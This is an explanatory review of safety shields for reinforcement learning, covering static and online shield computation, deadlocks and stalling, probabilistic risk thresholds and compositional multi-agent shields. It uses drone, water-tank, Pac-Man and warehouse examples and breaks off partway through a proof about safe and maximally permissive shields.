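# Safety shields for reinforcement learning: static and online methods, recoverability and the risk of trapped agents

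## What is a safety shield, and in what ways can a shielded agent be trapped?

A safety shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. Shields are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Trial and error often produces good behaviour eventually, but the errors made during learning can include crashes. A shield lets the agent keep learning while preventing the errors its designers cannot accept, or at least making them rare.

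### Learning by trial and error

The 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the running example of a drone that must deliver a package across a city without hitting a building. A map divides the city into cells, and the drone's *state* is the cell it occupies. In each cell the drone has up to four *actions*: north, east, south and west. Wind makes the outcome uncertain, so moving north from one cell takes the drone to the next cell with probability $p$ and into a building with probability $1-p$. After every move the drone receives a *reward*, which is positive for reaching the target, negative for a collision, and slightly negative for each step on the way. The drone is the agent, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

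Put together, these pieces form a *Markov decision process* (MDP): a set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$, and a function $P$ that gives, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the next states. A reward function $R$ comes on top. If the agent's first reward is $r_0$, its second $r_1$ and so on, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the sum

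$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this sum forbids a crash. A collision only lowers the total, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. The agent also starts without knowing $P$, so it learns that a move is bad by making it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent explores largely at random and repeats undesired actions many times before it settles on good ones. Heavier penalties for crashing help only after some crashes, and they don't guarantee that the finished policy is safe. The designers may have left a hazard out of the reward function, or the agent may meet a situation unlike any in its training. These failures matter much more with a real drone than in a simulator.

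### What a shield needs, and where the idea comes from

To judge actions before the agent tries them, a shield needs knowledge that the agent lacks, namely a safety requirement and a model of the parts of the environment relevant to it. "Safety" here means that something bad never happens, and that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. The drone's safety requirement is to avoid collisions, so the model can leave out the package, its destination and the temperature. Designers can therefore often build a shield for a task whose full model would be far too large to analyse.

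*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, 0 to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep any setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need this information. The protection holds only if the flow rates stay within the stated ranges.

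Shields grew out of runtime enforcement, a topic in formal methods (the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications). An enforcer watches another program and corrects it as it runs. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) lists the earlier techniques: Schneider's halted the offending program, Ligatti's suppressed or inserted actions, and Falcone's delayed actions until they had proved harmless. None of these suits a hardware circuit, which must output a value at every clock tick, so Bloem and colleagues proposed a component that corrects a bad output immediately. Attached to a traffic-light controller, it steps in if both roads are about to get a green light, and otherwise leaves the controller alone. They required it to ensure correctness with minimum interference. Later authors call a shield that blocks few actions *permissive*.

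Like the circuit, a flying drone cannot simply halt. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer published a related, independently developed method that relies on a theorem prover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extended shields to environments where accidents occur with some probability. By then, control engineers had long been building similar devices under other names, such as safety filters, run time assurance and the simplex architecture.

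### Before the agent or after it

A shield can occupy two positions. A *pre-shield* acts before the agent decides and hands it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* acts after the agent has decided: it passes a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both through a single quantity. Let $\text{risk}(s,a)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves as safely as possible from then on, and let $\delta$ be the highest risk that the user accepts. Then

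$$\text{pre}(s)=\{a : \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\},\qquad \text{post}(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a rule that picks the replacement. With $\delta=0$ the shield tolerates no risk at all.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Listing the choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged gives a pre-shield. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires the replacement rule $f$.

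So the shield's position matters more for learning than for safety. A pre-shield leaves the final choice with the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but it muddles the link between action and reward. If the agent picks north and the shield sends the drone west, the agent receives the reward for going west. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by crediting the reward to the action the drone carried out.

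### When the verdict comes, and what replaces a rejected action

People often run together two design choices that are better kept apart.

One difference between shields is when they work out which actions are safe. A *static shield* does this before the agent starts. Pranger and Könighofer's software, for instance, calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model once and looks up the stored results later. An *online shield* does it at run time, for the situations that the agent actually meets. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a service robot driving down a corridor. While the robot is on its way to the next junction, the shield analyses the turnings it could take there. The word "online" can be confusing, because a static shield also intervenes at run time. Pranger and Könighofer call the use of their precomputed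 shields the "online application phase".

The other design choice is what to do when the shield rejects an action. The shield can let the agent pick any safe action, draw one at random, or take the safe action closest to what the agent asked for. It can also hand control to a fixed *backup policy*, such as braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot, in the role of the agent, had passed out in a diving F-16. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have used the same manoeuvre for any pilot on any mission. A third option is to plan a recovery for the situation at hand. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a planner to look for a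 recovery that also makes progress on the task, because a fixed backup policy can lose much of the reward that a better recovery would have kept.

In principle, any method of checking actions can be combined with any method of replacing unsafe ones. A static shield can replace an unsafe action with whichever safe action the agent currently rates highest, and an online shield can use a braking manoeuvre that an engineer designed in advance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, treat monitoring and intervention as separate functions, and note that the fallback may be computed in advance, computed at run time or designed by hand. In practice, the two choices constrain each other. Krasowski and colleagues observe that when there is too little time to work out the full set of safe actions, a ready-made failsafe controller is the only feasible replacement. In some online shields, the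 check itself depends on the backup policy, because the shield allows an action only if a simulation shows that this policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards.

### Three ways to be trapped

A shield can follow its rule correctly at every step and still leave the agent in a bad position after many steps.

A *dangerous state* is one in which no safety violation has happened yet, but no choice of actions is guaranteed to prevent one, such as when a car is heading for a cliff too fast to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues use the cliff example to explain why a shield has to act long before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the stopping condition for a car approaching a wall. If full braking reduces speed by one unit per unit of time, a car at distance $d$ can stop in time only if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2\le 2d$. The highest safe speed is 4 at distance 8 and 2 at distance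 2. A car at distance 2 with speed 3 is therefore in a dangerous state, because it will hit the wall even under full braking.

A state counts as dangerous if the agent needs luck to stay safe there, even if a crash is not certain. In one cell of the drone's map, for example, the wind can push the drone into a building whether it heads north or east. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and a shield meant to guarantee absolute safety must keep the agent inside it.

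A *deadlock* is a state that is not unsafe but in which the shield allows no action. For example, a taxiing aircraft is deadlocked if turning left, turning right and going straight on all exceed the permitted risk. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study such an aircraft in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* and call these states "stuck". They show that when a shield checks only a fixed number of future steps (its *horizon*), the agent gets stuck in some environments even though it takes only allowed actions. They suggest ending autonomous control at that point, which is reasonable for a vehicle that can stop or has a human driver to take over, but not for a drone in mid-air with no pilot.

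*Stalling* means staying safe for ever without reaching the goal, as a delivery drone would if it never took off. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. A shield built only for safety would not intervene in such cases. The requirement that the drone eventually arrives is a *liveness* property. However long the drone has waited, it might still arrive later, so a violation can never be observed at any given moment. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes post-shielding for such requirements as largely unaddressed until then.

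Methods that prevent one of these traps can cause another. Suppose a drone has drifted into a narrow gap between two buildings. Its shield allows at most a 5% risk of collision, but flying on carries a 20% risk and turning back carries 30%. If that limit is fixed, the shield blocks both moves and the drone is deadlocked. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit relative to the safest action available, so that at least one action always passes. They acknowledge that the agent may then end up where every action is risky. Scarbro and colleagues point out that a relative limit gives no guarantee for the whole run, because the safest action in a state may be entirely unsafe. Their fixed limit does give such a guarantee, but only if no stuck states occur. Pranger and Könighofer's shield keeps to the fixed limit as long as some action meets it and otherwise allows the least risky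 action, so the drone would fly on at four times the risk its user had accepted.

Suppose instead that the drone can land on a flat roof at no risk. Once there, it is neither in a deadlock nor in danger. But if every way off the roof carries more than a 5% risk, a shield with a fixed 5% limit will let the drone land but never leave, so it cannot deliver the package. Hsu and colleagues note that finding some set of states in which a robot can remain safe is seldom hard, since standing still is usually enough in a static environment. Finding a set large enough for the robot to do its job is harder.

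## How is a static shield computed, and what does it guarantee?

A static shield keeps the agent inside the winning region. If the model has finitely many states, a program can compute this region exactly before the agent takes its first step. The program treats the model as a *safety game* between the agent and the environment. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment then picks the next state from those the action could lead to. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state; otherwise, the agent wins.

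The game ignores how likely each of the environment's moves is, so the agent's strategy has to survive even a gust that blows once in a million steps. A strategy that survives the worst possible play also survives any other, so the guarantee holds whether or not the environment is hostile. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone shares its airspace with a second drone, which the shield's model represents as trying to ram it. The shielded drone had no collisions in five training runs. An unshielded drone also learned to stay clear, but only after many collisions, and the shielded drone needed a fraction of the training time.

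### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $\delta(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program builds up a set $D$, starting with the unsafe states and making one pass after another over the model:

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{s : \delta(s,a)\cap D_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every action } a\}.$$

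A state joins $D$ if every action open to the agent gives the environment at least one reply that leads into $D$. On the drone's map, the cell where wind can push the drone into a building whether it flies north or east joins in the first pass. Cells from which the wind can force the drone into such a cell join later. The model has only finitely many states to add, so at some point a pass adds nothing and the program stops. The states that joined along the way are the dangerous states, and everything still outside $D$ is the winning region $W$. The finished shield is a table that lists, for each state in $W$, the actions that cannot lead out of it:

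$$\text{shield}(s)=\{a : \delta(s,a)\subseteq W\}.$$

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle has $d$ free cells between it and a wall and travels at speed $v$, which is at most 5. In each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than $d$. For now, each action has only one possible outcome.

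A vehicle that brakes from speed $v$ covers $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stands still. It can therefore stop only if

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

Speed 5 needs 10 cells, speed 4 needs 6, speed 3 needs 3 and speed 2 needs 1. The program doesn't use this formula, but its passes give the same answer. The table gives the distances that join $D$ at each speed.

| Pass | $v=2$ | $v=3$ | $v=4$ | $v=5$ |
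|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| 2 | – | 2 | 3–4 | 4–6 |
| 3 | – | – | 5 | 7–8 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 9 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |

The fifth pass adds nothing, so the computation ends with twenty dangerous states. A state added in pass $n$ leads to a crash in $n$ steps if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. For example, hard braking from $d=9$, $v=5$ leads to $d=5$, $v=4$, then to $d=2$, $v=3$, then to $d=0$, $v=2$. In the fourth step the vehicle slows to speed 1 but has no cell left to move into, so it crashes.

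If the vehicle is at $d=14$, $v=5$ and holds its speed, it moves to $d=9$, $v=5$, which is dangerous, so the shield blocks that action. The vehicle can't accelerate because it is already at top speed, so it has to brake, which takes it to $d=10$, $v=4$. There the agent may brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate.

A shield that blocked only immediate crashes would let the vehicle hold its speed twice, reaching $d=9$ and then $d=4$. The vehicle would then have to brake, arriving at $d=0$, $v=4$. There, even the hardest braking would carry it three cells into the wall, so the shield would have no action left to allow. The backward computation avoids this deadlock by ruling out the states that lead to it.

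Suppose the environment's part in the game is a tailwind that may push the moving vehicle one cell further in any step. Stopping from speed 5 takes four moves, so the wind can add up to four cells, and the vehicle may need 14 cells to stop instead of 10. The shield requires all 14, even if the wind rarely blows four times in a row.

### What the shield guarantees

A state in $W$ was never added to $D$, so it has at least one action whose outcomes are all in $W$. The shield therefore always has an action to allow. Every action it allows leads to a state in $W$, where the same argument applies. The agent therefore never enters an unsafe state, a dangerous state or a deadlock, however long it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues proved this for shields in reinforcement learning.

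They also proved that their shields interfere as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action would carry a risk of violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. Given the designers' model, the shield therefore has to block the action, even though it may be harmless in the real environment.

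Both proofs hold only if the model covers everything the real environment can do and the agent starts inside the winning region. If the starting state is outside this region, the designers learn this before the agent moves, and they can relax the requirement or redesign the system. The proofs do not guarantee progress. A vehicle stopped at $d=0$ is in the winning region, but if it has no reverse gear, it will stay there forever.

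### The water tank and other experiments

Some requirements concern the past as well as the present. The valve of the hot-water tank, for instance, must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's full requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step":

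$$\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level}<100)\\
&\wedge\ G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
&\wedge\ G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. A program translates the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads the valve setting and the water level each second. Its states record how recently the valve changed, and it enters an error state as soon as the sequence of readings breaks the requirement. Because the current state now includes the relevant history, the safety game only requires keeping the automaton out of its error state.

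A second automaton describes what the designers know about the tank, such as the limits on inflow and outflow. Together, the two automata form a game with 602 states. One of them, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the "paradise state", covers every case in which the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, such as filling faster than 2 litres a second. The agent counts as the winner there, because the shield's guarantee does not cover a tank that violates the model.

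Most of the 602 states are winning. Besides banning opening the valve above 93 litres, the shield keeps the valve open when the tank runs low, until the level reaches 4 litres. It does this because a valve that closes must stay closed for three seconds, and 3 litres could drain away in that time. In some states the shield blocks closing even though the level might well hold steady, because the level could also fall in the model.

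Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a set order without hitting walls. The smaller grid, 9 by 9 cells, also had bombs on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two steps in a row, and the larger one, 15 by 9, had an opponent circling the middle. The shield took 2 seconds to compute for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards. On the larger grid, the only version that found the best route was one in which the robot ranked three actions, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the robot received no penalty for the others. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with heavy penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score.

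In the third task, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise round a block. The shield required only information about which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the experiment ended. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing early without any rescued divers. The agent broke neither rule and learned about as well as without a shield. In the water tank task, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

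The models for these tasks were accurate, and in the grid worlds the model was an exact copy of the environment. The results therefore support the claim that a shield need not impair learning, but provide little evidence about how a shield performs when its model is only approximate.

### How the cost grows

A program can avoid rescanning the whole model in every pass by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions that are still safe, and updating it only when a successor of that state joins $D$. It then handles each transition only once. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the running time as $O(m)$, where $m$ is the number of transitions, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long.

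A static shield is hard to compute when the graph is large. With 100 possible distances and 6 speeds, the vehicle has 600 states. A model of two such vehicles has 360,000, and a model of three has 216 million. Each new variable multiplies the number of states, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

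### Coarser models and needless caution

Designers keep the graph small by leaving out irrelevant variables and grouping similar states into cells. A finite model has to group the values of continuous quantities such as position. The shield allows an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every state in that cell.

Suppose the vehicle's model records distance only in blocks of five cells (0–4, 5–9 and so on). This cuts the number of states to a fifth, but the model must then include the possibility that any move takes the vehicle into the next block. Stopping from speed 5 takes four moves, so the shield requires four whole blocks between the vehicle's own block and the wall. The smallest distance it allows at this speed is 20 cells, although 10 is enough. A vehicle at $d=14$, $v=5$ could stop with four cells to spare, but the coarse model classifies its state as dangerous.

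This error grows with every pass, and on a coarse enough grid every cell ends up marked unsafe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles an obstacle forever without touching it. On a grid of square cells one unit wide, each cell contains some point from which the object moves into a cell that the program has already marked unsafe. The program therefore marks every cell, which leaves no shield. A finer grid can solve the problem, but it takes much more computation.

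They fix this by changing the coordinates so that the cell edges follow the system's natural motion. If the grid measures angle and distance from the centre, the circling object always stays in the same ring. The same method works for the vehicle. Let $m=d-v(v-1)/2$ be the number of cells it would have to spare after braking to a stop. Braking leaves $m$ unchanged, so a model that records speed and groups values of $m$ into blocks gets the winning region exactly right, even with blocks of five.

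Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for an agent that must keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. They replaced the height coordinate with mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight. This shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and cut the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. In another task, a satellite had to collect rewards while avoiding obstacles. The agent's reward was 1.50 with a shield in the new coordinates and 1.12 with no shield. A shield in the old coordinates was over-cautious and lowered the reward to 0.79. Finding good coordinates takes some insight, and in two of the three cases the researchers relied on knowing the physics.

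Finding which cells an action can reach is hard when the motion follows complicated equations. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) simulate each action from regularly spaced points in every cell and record where they land. For the bouncing ball, this took 19 minutes, while a method that provably finds every reachable cell took 41 hours. However, the samples can miss an outcome, so the guarantee is statistical.

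Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, turned this method into an automatic tool. For the ball, it computed a shield of 1,430,000 cells in 218 seconds, then merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 regions, which makes the shield much easier to store on a small onboard computer. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, which puts the chance of failure in a run below 0.053% with 99% confidence. They also warn that leaving out a variable that affects safety can make a shield allow unsafe actions, whereas coarse cells make it too strict.

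### A separate shield for each agent

Exponential growth is worst when several agents share an environment, because each one adds its own variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids this growth by computing a small shield for each agent. Its main example is a line of cars in which every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Each second, a car speeds up by 2 metres per second, slows down by 2 or keeps its speed. It observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

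If a car has another car behind it, no shield for that car can guarantee a safe gap to the car in front. The car behind might ram it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control the gap ahead. In the safety game, the environment controls the car behind, so it can always win this way.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* solves this problem. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee without any assumptions that it won't hit the car in front. The designers can then compute the shield for the next car ahead on the assumption that this guarantee holds, which removes the move where the rear car rams it from the game. They continue up the line in the same way. Each shield relies only on guarantees already established, so no two shields depend on each other for their safety.

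The researchers stopped computing one central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the largest allowed gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, a separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for every controlled car in a line of ten. The method also worked for a chemical plant with ten storage units that feed one another, where the shields took less than a second to compute. In both cases, the researchers had to work out the guarantees by hand.

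Separate shields can still be stricter than a central one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The agents are like two vehicles at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, with 1 meaning "drive on". A central shield would let one vehicle cross while the other waited, but separate shields that allow only actions that are safe whatever the other vehicle does would keep both waiting.

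Adalat and colleagues therefore add promises to the shields. If the second vehicle's shield commits it to waiting, the first vehicle's shield can let the first vehicle cross. A program checks a set of promises together, so agents may rely on one another in a circle, which the fixed order of the 2024 method doesn't allow. During training, a learning algorithm searches the sets that passed the check for the one that brings the team the most reward.

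### Generating the model automatically

All these methods start from a formal model, which many machine-learning researchers lack the skills to write. Pranger and Könighofer consider this one of the main reasons shields are little used in practice. Their 2026 tool MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular library of test environments in which an agent moves around a two-dimensional grid. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat by accident, and other moving characters. It also automatically translates the definition of such an environment into a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A companion library, TempestPy, computes the shield from this model and connects it to standard training software.

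In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The adversary followed a fixed route, but the model let it move in whatever way was worst for the agent, and the shield allowed no risk. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end of training.

The tool stores every state individually, which limits it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation of the states. Automatic translation is possible only because a MiniGridSafe environment is a program whose rules are fully written down. A real city has no such definition, so the designers of a delivery drone would have to write the model themselves.

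## What can a shield promise when accidents cannot be ruled out?

If accidents are rare but possible almost everywhere, a shield computed from a safety game allows the agent few actions or none. Suppose a delivery drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, and a failure in the air always ends in a crash. Every airborne state is then dangerous, so the shield never lets the drone take off. If the model left out motor failures, the shield could let the drone fly, but the risk of a crash would remain.

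When accidents cannot be ruled out, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns each failure its probability and lets the shield allow a small risk. But once some risk is allowed, in some environments no shield can guarantee both safety and minimum interference, as the zero-risk shield does.

### Risk over a fixed number of steps

A shield usually cannot promise safety over unlimited time. If every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk of an accident, the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is $1-0.999^n$. This is 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99% after 5,000, and it approaches 100% as $n$ grows, so no policy could keep the long-run risk under any limit below 100%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the long-run risk in its test environments was often 100%.

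Many probabilistic shields therefore consider only a finite horizon of $h$ steps. The horizon might be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes. A short horizon also keeps the model small and gives errors in the estimated probabilities fewer steps to accumulate. But the shield checks nothing beyond the horizon, so it can allow an action that makes a crash in step $h+1$ certain.

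To judge an action, the shield needs the lowest risk that the agent could still achieve afterwards. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ within $h$ steps. This probability is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For any other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_h(s)=\min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a),\qquad \text{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

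The program first computes the values for one step, then uses them to compute the values for two steps, and so on up to $h$. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

One cell on the drone's map lies right beside a building. Flying east from there hits a building whatever the wind does, while flying north succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in a collision. The one-step risks are 100% and 5%, so $x_1=0.05$. If the drone flies east from the next cell to the west, it reaches the first cell with probability 0.95, and otherwise the wind carries it diagonally into another free cell. If that cell is safe for the next step, flying east has a two-step risk of $0.95\times 0.05=4.75\%$. A shield with a 5% limit allows the move, and one with a 3% limit blocks it.

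### Absolute and relative limits

A limit of this kind that is the same in every state is called an *absolute threshold*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% over a 20-step horizon, on a map where wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a 3% or 5% threshold, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a 0% threshold, it flew around them. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. The agents with a 3% or 5% threshold learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a 0% threshold.

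An absolute threshold can cause a deadlock, as it did for the drone in the narrow gap, where flying on carried a 20% risk and turning back 30%. Jansen and colleagues avoid this with a *relative threshold*. Their $\delta$-shield compares each action with the safest one available:

$$\text{shield}_\delta(s)=\{a : \delta\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\le \min_{a'}\text{risk}(s,a')\}.$$

Here $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strict the shield is. The shield allows only the safest actions at $\delta=1$, every action at $\delta=0$, and actions up to twice as risky as the safest one at $\delta=0.5$. In the gap, a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows both moves, and one with $\delta=0.8$ allows only flying on.

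The ratio gives odd results when the safest action carries very low or high risk. If the safest action carries no risk, any $\delta$ above zero rules out an action with even a one-in-a-million risk. If the safest action carries a 50% risk, a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows an action that is certain to end in a crash. An additive shield, which allows any action whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount, avoids both problems.

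### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They watched the ghosts in smaller mazes and counted how often each ghost turned each way, depending on roughly where the player was. They used these counts to set the probabilities in their model. The model left out which dots the player had already eaten, because dots don't affect safety. For a typical maze, this cut the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$.

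Even $10^{12}$ states are too many to analyse together, so the program calculated the risks for each state separately, over a horizon of ten steps. It ignored ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time, analysed the remaining ghosts one by one, and then combined the results. The calculation for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. During play, the shield lowered $\delta$ whenever the agent stopped making progress and restored it afterwards.

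The player gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
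| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends only when the player clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so these figures also show how often the shield failed. Ghosts still caught the shielded player in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically every game in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot prevent encirclement for long enough for the player to finish the game. The player ends up trapped after a series of allowed moves. In the largest maze, the shield mainly delayed capture. The average score there was 340 after the 500-point penalty, so the player ate an average of at least 84 dots before a ghost caught it.

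The second test used a warehouse in which forklifts fetch packages and carry them to a shared exit. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where most of the traffic meets. With no shielded crossings, the forklift finished its deliveries without a collision in 16% of runs. With two shielded crossings it did so in 31%, with four in 59% and with eight in 71%. Shielding more than eight made little further difference. A partial shield can therefore provide most of the benefit if the designers know which places are most dangerous.

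### How small risks add up

Neither a $\delta$-shield nor an absolute threshold limits the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues show why with a three-step example. Suppose a drone has to pass through three streets, and the risk of crashing over the whole flight must not exceed 20%. In each of the first two streets, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with none. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable.

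In the first street, the shield asks what would happen if the drone took the shortcut and then flew as safely as possible. The answer is $1-0.9^2=19\%$, so it allows the shortcut. If the drone survives, the same calculation in the second street again gives 19%, and the shield allows that shortcut too. A drone that takes both crashes with probability

$$1-0.9^3=27.1\%.$$

Each verdict was correct on the assumption that the drone would take no further optional risks. The shield applies that assumption again in every street and never counts the risks the drone has already survived.

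*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways a shield can handle accidents that cannot be ruled out. In its example, an agent can choose a safe action A or a risky action B at each step, and it stays within its 10% limit if it chooses B at most once. The question is whether the shield should allow B in the second step.

1. It can allow B every time, because the agent could still meet the limit by choosing A from then on. An agent that always chooses B then breaks the limit.
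2. It can allow B only if the agent hasn't already taken it. This keeps the total within the limit, but such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative. They also restrict the agent because of dangers that it has already escaped.
3. It can never allow B. That works in this example, but in other environments the same rule blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

The review uses the first option, which, like the classical shield, allows any action after which the requirement can still be met. Its probabilistic shields therefore limit the risk that remains if the agent behaves well, but not the risk that an actual agent runs.

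To limit the total risk, a shield has to consider more than the agent's current position. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds information to each state of the model, and its shield guarantees the limit during and after training. Heck and colleagues let the shield use the full history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. They then ask how good such a shield can be.

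### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every shielded policy reaches an unsafe state with a probability no higher than a set limit. A maximally permissive shield never changes a policy that meets the limit without it. When the limit is zero, the classical shield has both properties. But for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield has both.

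A drone at a crossroads illustrates the proof for a limit of 50%. The wind blows the drone into the left or the right street with equal probability. In each street, it can take a safe route home or a reckless one that always ends in a crash. The five states are the crossroads, the two streets, home and the crash. A policy that is reckless in only one street crashes in half of all runs, which is just within the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both always crashes.

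Now suppose the wind has blown the drone into the left street, and the drone chooses the reckless route.

- If the shield blocks this route, it also blocks it for the policy that is reckless only on the left, because nothing in the run so far tells the two policies apart. That policy is safe, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
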